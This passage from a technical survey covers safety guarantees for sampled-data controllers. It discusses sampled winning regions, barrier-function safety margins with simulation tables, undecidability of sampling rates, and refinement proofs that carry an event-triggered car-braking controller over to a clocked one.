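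Mitchell and Kaynama (2015) corrected this in *An Improved Algorithm for Robust Safety Analysis of Sampled Data Systems*. They check the two requirements separately, and prove that over any finite number of periods the result is exactly the sampled winning region, provided that readings arrive on schedule. They tested the method on a model of a quadrotor that had to keep its height between 0.5 and 2.8 metres, with a reading every 0.1 seconds. The new method found a clearly larger region than the old one and took 5 minutes instead of 173, although they suspect that a software quirk inflated the second figure.

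Irregular readings can shrink the winning region even when they arrive more often. Mitchell and Kaynama tested this with a particle that can move up and to the right through a passage with two corners. The longest time between readings was always 1. With regular readings, the entrance passage contained winning patches 0.5 wide. If a reading could come up to 0.1 early, the first patch shrank to 0.4 and the next to 0.3. If it could come 0.2 early, almost none of the entrance passage was safe for five readings. The time of the controller's next chance to turn is uncertain, and this uncertainty accumulates with each reading.

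These proofs apply to exact sets, but Mitchell and colleagues computed the sets numerically on a grid, which approximates the edge of each set and does not preserve the guarantee. They chose this method because it was convenient and had been accurate in practice, and they point to other methods that are sound but less accurate. Most of their results also cover only a finite number of periods, a limitation that *Ensuring Safety for Sampled Data Systems* later aimed to remove.

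### When a slower clock looks safer

A discrete-time model has its own winning region, which control engineers call its maximal control invariant set. This region can be misleading, as Schutz, Vallon and colleagues (2025) show in *On Sampling Time and Invariance*. They computed it at sampling times T = 0.5 and T = 1.5 for a double integrator whose position, speed and input all had to stay between −10 and 10. Although the formulas for the state at each sample were exact, the set for T = 0.5 lay inside the set for T = 1.5, which wrongly suggests that a slower controller can keep the system safe from states where a faster one cannot.

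A hand calculation shows what went wrong. Suppose the mass is at position 10, the edge of the safe set, and is moving outwards at speed 5. With an input of −6.67 held for 1.5 seconds, it returns to position 10 with speed −5, and can then stop inside the limits. The model with T = 1.5 checks the position only at the end of each step, so it accepts the starting state even though the mass reaches 11.875 in between. The model with T = 0.5 rejects this state because no allowed input can bring the mass back within half a second. However, it still accepts position 10 with an outward speed of 2.5, from which the mass also leaves the safe set, though by a smaller distance.

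Their solution separates how often the model checks the state from how often the controller acts. The model keeps a short time step T_s, and the controller may change its input only every M steps. For a set Ω, let Pre^M(Ω) be the states from which one constant input keeps all of the next M sampled states in Ω. If X is the set of allowed states, the algorithm starts with Ω₀ = X and repeats

Ω_(i+1) = Pre^M(Ω_i) ∩ Ω_i

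until the set stops changing. The result is the maximal M-step hold control invariant set, C^M. With M = 1 it is the ordinary invariant set.

If the algorithm finishes for both M and M + 1, then C^(M+1) ⊆ C^M. An input that keeps the next M + 1 states in Ω also keeps the next M states there, so Pre^(M+1)(Ω) lies inside Pre^M(Ω). The algorithm starts from X in both cases, and by induction the set for M + 1 stays inside the set for M in every round.

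A controller can switch from a slow clock to a faster one anywhere in the slow clock's set, because the faster clock's set contains it. Before switching back, it must return the state to the slow clock's set.

The order depends on both controllers sharing the same short time step. With arbitrary periods, a slower controller can do better. In the Y-shaped passage, a particle that starts at (3, 3) reaches the junction after 3 seconds. A controller that acts every 3 seconds can straighten the particle's course in time, but one that acts every 2 seconds cannot. The slower controller cannot do better if its period is a whole multiple of the faster one's, because the faster controller can repeat its last action.

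The basic M-step set guarantees safety only at multiples of T_s. To account for motion between those times and for errors in the model, Schutz and colleagues add a disturbance whose bound grows with each step after a reading and resets at the next reading. Pre^M then keeps only the states whose held input works for every disturbance within the bound. The robust sets are nested in the same way. If the bound covers the difference between the model and the machine at every moment, the machine stays in the robust set at all times.

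They illustrate the bound with the system ẋ = sin x + u, which they approximate by ẋ = x + u for |x| ≤ 1. The error after t seconds is at most (eᵗ − 1)/6. This bound is 0.018 after 0.1 seconds but 0.29 after one second, which is more than a quarter of the distance from the centre to the limit. Schutz and colleagues warn that if the bounds are too generous, the robust set can be very small or even empty.

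A follow-up, *Safe Adaptive-Sampling Control via Robust M-Step Hold Model Predictive Control* (2026), relaxes the definition by letting the state leave the invariant set during a hold, as long as it meets the safety constraints at every step and returns to the set at least every M steps. Mitchell and Kaynama's correction uses the same idea.

### Controllers that must act ever faster

With a short enough period, the point on the line keeps its whole winning region. Not every system with a winning continuous-time controller has such a period. Cassez, Henzinger and Raskin (2002) give a counterexample in *A Comparison of Control Problems for Timed and Hybrid Systems*.

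Their system is a timed automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of locations according to its clocks. The controller has to keep it going round a loop of three locations. Each time round, the system spends a total of one time unit in the first two locations and must then wait in the third for some positive time, however short. The controller loses once these waits add up to more than a fixed limit, which is less than one time unit.

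A continuous-time controller can stay within the budget forever by halving its wait in each round, but a sampled controller must wait at least one sampling period in every round. If the period is 0.01, the sampled controller exceeds the budget after at most 100 rounds. A shorter period delays this but doesn't prevent it.

Control theorists already knew of controllers that win by acting infinitely often in a finite time, for example at times 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. This behaviour is called Zeno, and requiring time to increase without bound excludes it. The controller in this example meets that requirement. It acts only about three times per time unit, so a limit on the number of actions per time unit would not exclude it either, but the gaps between some of its actions shrink towards zero. Event triggers can have the same defect. Cassez and colleagues conclude that only a fixed minimum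 gap would make such a controller realistic, but that this changes the problem into a discrete-time one.

They then prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether some sampling rate is fast enough for a given system, even if the system is a timed automaton. They build an automaton that imitates a simple computer with two counters and stores each counter as the difference between two clocks, measured in sampling periods. A shorter period allows larger numbers. The automaton can follow the computation to a given point only if the period is short enough for all the numbers that arise, and no algorithm can tell in general whether such a computation ever reaches that point.

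The problem is decidable when the sampling rate is known, even for rectangular automata, a broader class in which each variable changes at a rate between constant bounds. A designer can therefore try one sampling rate after another and will eventually find a suitable one if it exists, but the search may never end if none does.

Related questions can be easier. Abdulla, Krcal and Yi (2010) prove in *Sampled Semantics of Timed Automata* that an algorithm can decide whether some sampling rate preserves every sequence of events that a timed automaton can produce, ignoring the events' exact times. They also show that the difficulty depends on strict inequalities, such as the requirement in Cassez and colleagues' example that the wait be longer than zero. If an automaton's conditions use only "at least" and "at most", a time step of 1 preserves all its sequences.

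For a particular controller, one can sometimes prove that a fast enough sampling rate exists. *Reach-Avoid Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility via Input Constrained Backstepping* (2026) proves this for a controller that must reach a target without leaving the safe set. Under the paper's assumptions, the controller keeps its guarantee with any sampling period shorter than some bound T*.

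### How the cost grows with dimension

The sampled winning region is hard to compute for systems with many state variables. Methods that divide the state space into a grid can handle nonlinear dynamics and safe sets of almost any shape, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, four need 100 million and twelve need 10²⁴. According to Kaynama and colleagues, these methods are in most cases practical only for systems with fewer than four dimensions.

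Treating the held input as part of the state adds less computation than another state variable would, because the input does not change during a period. Mitchell and colleagues could therefore run a separate calculation for each of a few input values. They used 3 to 7 values, compared with 60 to 200 grid points for each state variable, and using more values made little difference. If the sample misses the best input, the computed region can only be too small. For the point on the line, testing only the two extreme pushes when gentler ones are available would halve the longest period that appears to work.

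Representing the sets with ellipsoids takes less computation, which grows roughly with the cube of the dimension. Kaynama and colleagues used ellipsoids for continuous-time control of a quadrotor with twelve state variables in an unknown wind. But the method requires linear dynamics, and it replaces each set with ellipsoids that fit inside it. In the sampled version, Mitchell and colleagues found that this approximation could become empty even when the true region was not.

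*A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* builds a winning region from individual states instead of computing with whole sets. Starting from a state known to be winning, the algorithm picks a random direction and repeatedly halves an interval to find the last state in that direction from which the system can stay safe. It repeats this in many directions and joins the resulting points into a solid with flat faces. To keep the system safe between readings, it requires each sampled state to stay at least MT from the edge of the safe set, where M is now the system's greatest speed. The method handled a twelve-dimensional example, but it works only for linear systems with convex safe sets, over a finite time and without an opponent.

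## Safety margins that cover the time between samples

When a system has too many variables for anyone to compute its sampled winning region, a designer can keep the barrier function from the continuous-time proof and make its condition stricter. The filter applies this condition at each reading, with a margin large enough to cover whatever can happen before the next one. Setting the margin requires only a few bounds on how the system moves, but if those bounds are loose, the filter can block most safe behavior.

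### Deriving the margin

The continuous-time condition is ḣ ≥ −αh. The amount by which an input u satisfies it at state x is c(x, u) = ḣ(x, u) + αh(x). Checking c ≥ 0 at a reading x_k does not guarantee that c stays nonnegative until the next reading, because the state changes while the input is held fixed. A safety margin that covers this interval can be derived in three steps.

First, bound the motion. If the state never moves faster than Δ, it stays within a distance ΔT of x_k until the next reading. Second, bound how much worse c can get over that distance. Suppose that, with the input held, c changes by at most L per unit of distance. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant, and here it has three parts,

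L = L₁ + L₂u_max + αL₃,

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, L_g h and h, and u_max is the size of the largest input. Third, subtract the possible loss in advance by requiring c(x_k, u) ≥ LΔT. Then c cannot fall below zero before the next reading, the continuous-time condition holds at every instant of the hold, and the original proof applies.

Breeden and colleagues write conditions of this kind as

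ḣ(x_k, u) ≥ −αh(x_k) + ν

and call ν the controller margin. It is a rate, and a larger one forces the controller to act more strongly at the same state. They also define a physical margin δ, which is the largest reserve h at which the filter no longer lets h fall at all. Without a margin this happens only on the boundary, where h = 0. With a constant margin it happens at h = ν/α, so the filter may keep the system out of the whole strip between there and the boundary.

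The same three steps work for more complicated safe sets. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Usevitch, 2026) describes the safe set of a group of agents by a symmetric matrix H(x), which must have no negative eigenvalue. One such matrix can require, for example, that a certain number of constraints from a list hold. The smallest eigenvalue cannot fall by more than the size of the change in the matrix, so a large enough margin on that eigenvalue keeps the system safe between samples. The margin uses a speed bound for the whole group, which for identical agents grows with the square root of their number. The paper also extends the method to groups in which some agents try to make the system unsafe.

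### Four ways to bound the loss

The simplest margin uses the largest values of L and Δ anywhere in the safe set. An older version of this margin used Δ(e^(λT) − 1)/λ in place of ΔT, where λ is L without the part that contains α. The older expression is always larger than ΔT and grows exponentially with the period T.

A local bound uses the worst values among only the states the system can reach before the next reading. The filter must find these values while it runs, but a slow-moving system no longer needs a margin large enough for top speed.

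A reachable-set bound replaces the product LΔT with the largest fall in c over the reachable states and admissible inputs. It is never larger than the Lipschitz bound over the same states.

All these methods keep the continuous-time condition true throughout the hold, which is more than safety requires. It is enough for h itself to stay non-negative, and Breeden and colleagues use this in their fourth method. Let η be the largest value of −ḧ over the reachable states and admissible inputs, or zero if −ḧ is never positive. It measures how sharply h can bend downwards during a hold. The filter requires

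ḣ(x_k, u) ≥ −(γ/T)h_k + ½Tη, with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

The proof is short. Suppose h_k ≥ 0. Since ḧ ≥ −η during the hold, integrating twice gives, τ seconds after the reading,

h(τ) ≥ h_k + ḣ(x_k, u)τ − ½ητ².

Substituting the filter's condition for ḣ gives

h(τ) ≥ (1 − γτ/T)h_k + ½ητ(T − τ).

Neither term is negative for any τ between 0 and T. The system therefore stays safe for the whole hold and starts the next one with h ≥ 0, so the argument repeats as long as some input satisfies the condition. Here γ/T corresponds to α, so γ ≤ 1 is the same limit as αT ≤ 1 in the example where the point overshot. The new term ½Tη accounts for curvature, which was absent from that example.

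The physical margin follows by setting the right-hand side of the filter's condition to zero, which gives δ = T²η/(2γ). Halving the period cuts it to a quarter. For the Lipschitz bound the physical margin is

ν/α = (L₁ + L₂u_max)ΔT/α + L₃ΔT.

A larger α shrinks the first term but not the second, so however the designer tunes the filter, there remains at least L₃ΔT, which falls only in proportion to T. The controller margin ½Tη is at most half of the corresponding Lipschitz margin. No general proof shows whether the controller margin is smaller or larger than the reachable-set margin.

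### Margins in simulation

Breeden and colleagues simulated a unicycle robot with a top speed of 5 and a limited turning rate that had to drive round an obstacle of radius 10. The table gives the global version of each margin.

| Method | Controller margin, T = 0.1 | Physical margin, T = 0.1 | Physical margin, T = 0.01 | Physical margin, T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Lipschitz bound | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
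| Lipschitz bound | 570 | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Reachable-set bound | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| Second-derivative bound | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

The 10⁵⁰ comes from the exponential. Comparing it with the 570 below implies that λT was about 114. The bound is valid, but no input could satisfy a filter that used it.

The physical margins make the first three methods look less conservative than they were in the simulations, because these margins are lower limits, approached only as α grows without bound. The simulations used α = 1 for these methods, which makes the physical margin numerically equal to the controller margin. For the global Lipschitz bound, that margin is 570, or 57 times the obstacle's radius. The robot turned away from its target under this filter and under the older and local Lipschitz versions, but it went around the obstacle under the reachable-set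 and second-derivative filters.

A second obstacle then left a corridor only 0.3 wide. The robot got through with either second-derivative filter, global or local, but stopped with the local reachable-set filter, the best of the others.

In another simulation, a spacecraft had to turn an instrument without pointing it at the sun. At T = 0.1, the global controller margins ranged from 14.2 for the older bound to 0.12 for the second-derivative bound. The controller and physical margins ranked the filters differently. The global second-derivative filter had a larger controller margin than the local Lipschitz and reachable-set filters, but it let the instrument point closer to the sun because its physical margin was about ten times smaller. The physical margin is therefore the better guide for a designer who needs the system to work near the boundary.

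### What the margins cost the car

The car's shield can use an even simpler margin, which bounds the fall in h directly. If the car never exceeds 30 m/s, h falls at no more than 30 × 1.5 = 45 m/s, so h falls by at most 22.5 metres in a period of 0.5 s. The shield is therefore sound if it allows any action when h is at least 22.5 metres and brakes otherwise.

At 20 m/s the global margin is too cautious. The car can reach only 21 m/s before the next reading, which lowers the bound to 15.75 metres, and the exact drop under full acceleration is 15.375 metres. The global margin therefore forbids acceleration along 7.125 metres of road where accelerating is safe.

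The general formulas can be much worse. The next table applies them to the car at 20 m/s with T = 0.5 s and α = 1/T = 2, and shows the reserve h at which each filter first allows full braking and full acceleration.

| Margin | Reserve needed to brake | Reserve needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (exact thresholds) | 0 m | 15.375 m |
| Second-derivative bound | 0.375 m | 15.375 m |
| Local reachable-set bound | 16.1 m | 31.1 m |
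| Local Lipschitz bound | 67.8 m | 82.8 m |
| Global Lipschitz bound, speeds up to 30 m/s | 129.6 m | 144.6 m |

The car's −ḧ equals a(1 + a/B), which is largest under full acceleration, giving a second-derivative bound of 2 × 1.5 = 3 m/s². With this bound, the controller margin is 0.75 m/s and the physical margin is 0.375 metres. The threshold for full acceleration is exact because h then falls along a parabola with this curvature.

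The Lipschitz bounds are poor because they ignore direction. At 30 m/s, an extra metre per second of speed reduces the reserve by 7.5 metres, while a metre of travel reduces it by one. In half a second the car travels about 15 metres but changes its speed by at most 2 m/s. The formula multiplies the larger sensitivity by the larger motion, as if all 15 units of motion were changes of speed. The result also depends on the units. If the designer measured speed in units of 2/15 m/s, the unavoidable part L₃ΔT would fall from 114.5 metres to 30.

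The reachable-set bound avoids this mistake but has a smaller flaw, because it uses the worst state reachable under any input, not just the proposed one. A car must therefore keep enough margin for accelerating even when the proposed action is to brake.

A shield that checks a single proposed action can use a smaller margin than any filter in the table, because it needs to bound −ḧ only for that action. Braking and coasting never make ḧ negative, so they need no margin, and all three actions get the exact thresholds from the sampled winning region. The published methods take the worst case over all inputs because their filters choose the input by solving an optimisation problem, and the margin must be fixed before that input is known.

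### When a safe input exists

In the second-derivative row of the table, no action satisfies the condition while h is between 0 and 0.375 metres, although braking is still safe there. A shield with a known fallback can brake, but a filter that only searches for an input satisfying its condition will find none, and its guarantee no longer holds from that reading on.

Breeden and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this never to happen. Suppose that at every safe state some input achieves

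ḣ ≥ −Γh + m

for positive constants Γ and m, and let M be the largest value of −ḧ in the safe set. Then the second-derivative condition always has a solution if T is at most γ/Γ and at most 2m/M. On the boundary, where h = 0, the assumption means that some input must push h upwards at a rate of at least m.

The car has no such input, since its h is already computed assuming full braking, which can at best hold h constant. A designer could instead compute h as if the brakes delivered only 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, full braking would then raise h at 6.7 m/s, but the required stopping distance would grow from 50 metres to 66.7. The rate at which h rises would also shrink to zero as the car slows down, so the theorem would still not cover a car near standstill.

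Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, meet the same trade-off with barrier functions that a computer constructs. Their method handles robots whose equations contain sines and cosines by treating cos θ and sin θ as extra variables whose squares add up to 1. The offline proof produces a barrier function and a controller that keeps the system in the certified set. It also gives a rate λ(x) such that, under this controller, h never falls faster than λ(x)h. While the robot runs, the filter uses the second-derivative margin and a fixed rate α that satisfies

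λ_max ≤ α ≤ 1/T.

The lower limit ensures that the proof's own controller would pass the filter if there were no margin, and the upper limit restricts how much reserve a single hold may use up. Neither limit guarantees that an input will satisfy the condition once the filter adds the margin. To guarantee this, the controller would have to push inwards on the boundary by at least the margin. A higher α does not help, because αh is zero on the boundary. Requiring a stronger push in the offline proof would help, but it would shrink the certified set.

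The tests used simulated models of a turning vehicle and a multirotor, with T = 0.05 s and α = 19.98, just under the limit of 20. The robots had to reach goals on the far side of a round obstacle, from 500 starting points for the vehicle and 443 for the multirotor. The filter always found an input and every run stayed safe. Computing the margin and the input took a median of 1.9 to 9.2 milliseconds, out of the 50 available. However, these runs used an estimate of η from a numerical search that was not proven to have found the maximum, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

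The choice of barrier function strongly affected how often the vehicle reached its goal. Chaubey and colleagues compared their function with one built from a piecewise approximation of the same dynamics, using the same kind of margin and the same period. With their own function, the vehicle reached the goal in all 500 runs and typically passed about a millimetre from the obstacle. With the other, it kept about 31 centimetres away and reached the goal in only 92 runs. Within the model, the extra distance made the vehicle no safer, but a millimetre gives little protection if the model is slightly wrong.

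Loosening γ can also restore feasibility, which is how the adjustable filter of Liu and colleagues succeeded where their fixed one had no admissible input. Their filter requires h at the next reading to be at least ωe^(−αT)h_k, where ω is normally 1. In the notation used here, γ = 1 − ωe^(−αT), which was 0.18 in their tests. When the constraints conflict, the optimiser may lower ω towards zero, which raises γ towards 1. The safety proof still holds for every γ in that range, but the robot may approach the boundary less gently.

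The margin also extends to constraints that the input affects only indirectly. For example, a robot's acceleration changes its velocity immediately but its position only later, so when h depends on position alone, ḣ does not contain the input. The filter instead controls ψ = ḣ + α₁h, whose derivative contains the input, and applies the margin to ψ. If ψ and h both start non-negative and ψ stays non-negative throughout every hold, h stays non-negative too. The drawback is that the margin then depends on the second derivative of ψ, which is harder to bound.

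### Predicting the next reading

A filter can avoid derivatives of h altogether by predicting where each input will take the system. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, require

h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x_k) + δ,

where x_(k+1) is the predicted state at the next reading, γ is between 0 and 1, and δ is now a buffer that the designer chooses. Without the buffer this would be an ordinary discrete-time barrier condition, which says nothing about the time between readings.

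If h changes by at most G per unit of distance and the state moves at a speed of at most Δ, then h at any moment of the hold is within GΔT of its final value. So if the system ends the hold with h at or above a buffer δ, where δ ≥ GΔT, it was safe throughout the hold. If the system starts outside the safe set, the same condition raises h by at least δ in every period, so the system enters the set after finitely many steps.

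This approach suits constraints that the usual barrier condition cannot handle. One example is keeping a vehicle from rolling over on uneven ground, where safety depends on the commanded speed and turning rate as well as on the state. In simulation, the filter prevented rollovers that the unfiltered controller would have caused.

The prediction must be accurate enough to include the input's effect. For a mass whose acceleration is the input u, the crudest numerical method predicts the next position as p + Tv, which does not contain u. The exact formula adds ½T²u. Tan and colleagues show that for Runge–Kutta methods, the order of the method must be at least the number of times one has to differentiate h before the input appears. The filter can cover the remaining prediction error with a second buffer, which for the standard fourth-order method shrinks as T⁵.

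The input can appear in the condition and still be too weak to satisfy it. The definition assumes that every state has an admissible input that satisfies the condition, and this can easily fail if h is just the distance to a wall. For example, a mass might be 0.1 from the wall and moving towards it at speed 2, with T = 0.1 and inputs between −10 and 10. Without braking, it would travel 0.2 before the next reading. The strongest braking reduces this only to 0.15, so the mass still hits the wall. The car's h avoids this problem because it includes the stopping distance.

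The buffer δ is also proportional to T, so it can be as wasteful as a Lipschitz margin. For the car it is 114.5 metres. The car needs no buffer if h is predicted exactly at the end of the hold, because none of the car's actions raises h and so h is lowest then. The paper's simulation of a mass near a position limit stayed safe with δ = 0.01, although the formula requires at least 0.2 for the starting speed of 2 and T = 0.1. The theorem therefore does not cover that run, but the result suggests that a much smaller buffer is often enough.

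### Accepting a small violation, or pushing back

Practical safety keeps the original filter and allows h to fall as low as −d. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* gives a condition on the sampling period T, and solving it for d shows that the tolerated violation is proportional to T. A designer who cannot tolerate any violation can apply the filter to h − d instead of h. If the paper's assumptions hold for this smaller set, the original h then stays at or above zero. The distance d now serves as a physical margin, and it shrinks with T at the same rate as a Lipschitz margin.

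*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* also offers a way to keep the original set. It adds (1/ε)L_g h to the controller's input (transposed if there are several inputs), which pushes h upwards in proportion to the input's influence on it. If |L_g h| is at least μ near the boundary, the system stays safe whenever

T < μ / (B(εL + M)),

where L and M are the Lipschitz constants of the original controller and of L_g h, and B is the top speed of the state under the new controller. A smaller ε gives a stronger push, but the push also makes the state move faster and so raises B. Beyond some point, a stronger push therefore requires faster sampling.

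In a cruise-control simulation with ε = 2.5, the adjusted controller kept the original set safe at high sampling frequencies but not at low ones. According to the paper, its constants are hard to find in practice, and its bound is conservative because it assumes the state always moves away from the last reading as fast as possible.

The method would not work for the car. L_g h is zero when the car is parked, so no positive μ exists for the whole boundary. The theorem also allows unlimited input, but a car on the boundary is already braking as hard as it can.

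### Continuous-time filters in simulated training

Yang and colleagues run a continuous-time filter in stepped training simulations. If the agent's proposed velocity v satisfies ∇h·v ≥ −αh, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, it adds the smallest correction in the direction of ∇h that meets this condition. A single formula gives the filtered velocity, so the simulator can filter thousands of parallel runs without solving an optimisation problem in each.

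Their theorem allows a violation of up to μ(T)/(αT), where μ(T) is again the one-step error from treating h as straight. If the curvature of h is at most K and the speed is at most s, then μ(T) is at most ½Ks²T², and the violation is at most Ks²T/(2α). With K = 1 per metre, s = 1 m/s, α = 1 per second and the 0.005 s step of their humanoid simulations, that is 2.5 millimetres. This guarantee, called practical safety, is usually good enough during training in simulation.

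The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. The agent must control its velocity directly, h must be smooth, and the filtered system must stay in some bounded region, which the theorem does not prove. A stronger result holds for a single round obstacle. The distance to the obstacle curves upwards along any straight path, so the straight-line estimate is never too high, and with αT ≤ 1 the filter is safe even between readings. With several obstacles, the paper takes h to be the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. This function has a kink wherever two of them are equally near, so the smoothness assumption fails there.

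An agent trained with a filter alone evidently comes to depend on it. Yang and colleagues tested this in a navigation task with 1,000 random test layouts. An agent trained with the filter succeeded in 98.8% of them while the filter stayed on, but in only 38.7% when it was switched off. An agent trained without any safety measure succeeded in 51.4%. An agent trained with both the filter and a reward for proposing safe actions succeeded in 99.0% with the filter on and 92.7% with it off.

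They then trained a humanoid robot with both the filter and the reward, and ran the trained policy on real hardware without the filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high. The theorem covers a point that moves exactly as commanded, so it does not extend to this robot, which has legs, inertia and noisy sensors, and walks with nothing checking its actions.

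## Turning a proof for an event-triggered controller into one for a clocked controller

Engineers usually derive margins like these by hand, and a slip in the algebra can make a shield unsound. If they write the controller and the car's motion as one program, a theorem prover can check the whole argument. The proof is easiest for an idealised controller that reacts at the exact moment the car reaches the boundary. To cover a real controller, which runs on a clock, they then prove that it can do nothing the idealised one could not.

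### Two programs for one car

Hybrid programs combine ordinary program steps with differential equations, and differential dynamic logic lets us prove what they can do. We need only the following notation for the car, where α and β stand for programs.

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a := e | Set a to the value e |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
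| α∗ | Repeat α any number of times, including none |
| x′ = f & Q | Let x follow the equation for any length of time while Q stays true |
| [α]φ | φ is true after every run of α |

Logicians call [α] the box modality. A differential equation may stop after any length of time, so a proof of [α]φ covers every moment of the car's motion, including those between readings.

Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Here, plant stands for d′ = −v, v′ = a, with v ≥ 0 throughout. As before, h = d − v²/(2B) is the distance that would be left over if the car braked at once. The event-triggered program is

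event = ((a := −B ∪ (?h > 0; a := A)); (plant & h ≥ 0 ∪ plant & h ≤ 0))∗

In each round the controller either brakes or, if h is positive, accelerates, and then the car moves. Under the condition h ≥ 0, the period of motion has to end when h reaches zero, so the controller decides again at that moment. The alternative condition, h ≤ 0, lets the car continue past the boundary if the controller makes a bad decision there. Without this alternative, the model would halt at the boundary, and even a car that always accelerated would count as safe.

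The clocked program replaces the boundary with a stopwatch t:

clocked = ((a := −B ∪ (?h ≥ r_T; a := A)); t := 0; (plant, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T))∗

Here the car moves for at most T seconds before the next decision, and r_T is the reserve it must have before it may accelerate.

The event-triggered program is easy to prove safe. If h starts at or above zero, it stays there, because the car can accelerate only while h is positive, and at h = 0 it has to brake, which keeps h constant. The proof doesn't depend on how long anything takes. But no computer can run this program as written, because it would have to sense continuously to catch the moment when h = 0. In *Differential Refinement Logic*, Loos and Platzer (2016) give the example of a car that should start braking 10 feet from a stop sign, where a controller can easily miss the exact moment. They add that a fixed distance is a poor trigger because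 a fast car needs more room, and they use d ≥ v²/(2B) instead.

### The clocked acceleration test

The worst case determines r_T. The car passes the test and accelerates at A, and the next reading comes as late as the program allows, after T seconds. The sampled winning region already gave the distance this requires:

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

Expanding the square and collecting terms gives

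d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

The last term, r_T, is the sum of two distances. The first is the distance the car travels during the period, AT²/2 + vT. The second is the extra stopping distance it needs because it ends the period faster, which is A/B times the first. The table shows both for a car starting the period at 20 m/s, which could stop within 50 metres if it braked at once.

| Sampling period T | Distance driven | Extra stopping distance | Total added, r_T | Acceleration allowed from |
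|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10.25 m | 5.125 m | 15.375 m | 65.375 m |
| 0.1 s | 2.01 m | 1.005 m | 3.015 m | 53.015 m |
| 0.01 s | 0.200 m | 0.100 m | 0.300 m | 50.300 m |

Since these thresholds are exact, the test never forbids full acceleration where it would have been safe.

The program also lets the controller act early, since T is only an upper limit. This is safe for the car because the reserve used up after t seconds, (A/B + 1)(At²/2 + vt), grows with t, so the latest possible reading is the worst one. Early readings shrank the winning region in the passages that Mitchell and Kaynama studied, but their particle had to turn at the right moment, whereas the car can brake at any time.

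### Four changes that carry the proof across

Loos and Platzer extended differential dynamic logic with formulas that compare two programs. The formula α ≤ β means that β can reach every state that α can reach. In that case α refines β, and safety carries over:

if α ≤ β and [β]φ, then [α]φ.

So if the clocked program refines the event-triggered one, it is safe too. In *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, Prebet and Platzer (2026) turn an event-triggered program into a clocked one in four changes, using a car like this one as their example. They prove in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that each change is a refinement.

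| Change | Before | After | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a branch | plant & h ≥ 0 ∪ plant & h ≤ 0 | plant & h ≥ 0 | None |
| Add a clock | plant & h ≥ 0 | t := 0; (plant, t′ = 1 & h ≥ 0) | Nothing else uses t |
| Tighten the guard | ?h > 0 | ?h ≥ r_T | r_T is positive |
| Replace the boundary by a time limit | h ≥ 0 | t ≤ T | h stays non-negative during every hold |

Dropping a branch is always a refinement, because a program with fewer choices cannot reach any new states.

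Adding a clock takes more care because even a variable that nothing else uses can change what a program does. Prebet and Platzer give the example of inserting `?x = 0; x := 1` into a program that does not otherwise use x. If x starts at zero, these steps are harmless when run once, but in a loop the test fails on the second pass and blocks the program. The car's clock avoids this because each pass resets it to zero without testing it first. To compare a program that has a clock with one that does not, Prebet and Platzer let both finish by setting t to an arbitrary value, so that only the other variables are compared. Handling the clock this way takes more than half of the prover's internal steps for the whole transformation, but the user enters only 5 to 10 steps by hand, about as many as for each of the other changes.

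Tightening the guard is a refinement if h ≥ r_T implies h > 0. Prebet and Platzer prove this implication from the assumption that A, B and T are positive, but it also requires v ≥ 0, which is a condition in the plant. Without that condition, the car could roll backwards at 10 m/s. With T = 0.5 s, the formula would then give r_T = −7.125 metres, and the new guard would be looser than the old one.

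At this point the controller is the clocked one, but its motion still stops at h = 0, which a clock cannot guarantee. Replacing h ≥ 0 with t ≤ T is not a refinement in general, because a car can easily cross the boundary within T seconds. It is one only if

[plant, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T] h ≥ 0

holds after every decision the new controller can make, in every round. If the controller brakes, h stays constant. If it accelerates, h falls by at most r_T, and the guard has checked that h was at least that large.

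This part of the proof deals with the delay, and Prebet and Platzer call it the essence of the transformation. This part would fail with the old guard, because that guard allows the acceleration from 50.1 metres that took the car over the line.

For this car, the last change alone is enough to prove safety, because h ≥ 0 implies d ≥ 0. The event-triggered proof mainly helps the designer find a boundary that works. Prebet and Platzer suggest revising the event-triggered design until its proof succeeds, and only then moving to a clocked controller.

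### How much work refinement saves

Before the logic included refinement, changing a model meant proving everything again. *Refactoring, Refinement, and Reasoning* (Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer, 2014) mentions a robot model that researchers converted from event-triggered to time-triggered and then verified a second time for all its properties.

Loos and Platzer instead proved the refinement once for a general template with a normal mode and an evasive mode. To apply it, a designer has to check three conditions:

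- The clocked guard implies the event-triggered guard.
- The evasive action, held for up to T, keeps the system inside the boundary.
- Any action that passes the clocked guard does the same.

These are all statements about real numbers, with no programs or differential equations, and an algorithm can always decide statements of this kind. But the template requires that the differential equation has a solution the logic can express, and that the system never leaves the boundary once it starts inside.

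They tested the template on a cruise-control system that keeps two cars in one lane from colliding. The original proof for the clocked system took 656 manual steps, while the event-triggered version took 4. With refinement, the proof for the clocked system took 133 steps: those 4, 50 for the template and 79 for the third condition. The prover proved the other two conditions automatically. A designer can reuse the template's 50 steps for any system that fits it, so nearly all the new work goes into showing that an approved action stays safe until the next reading.

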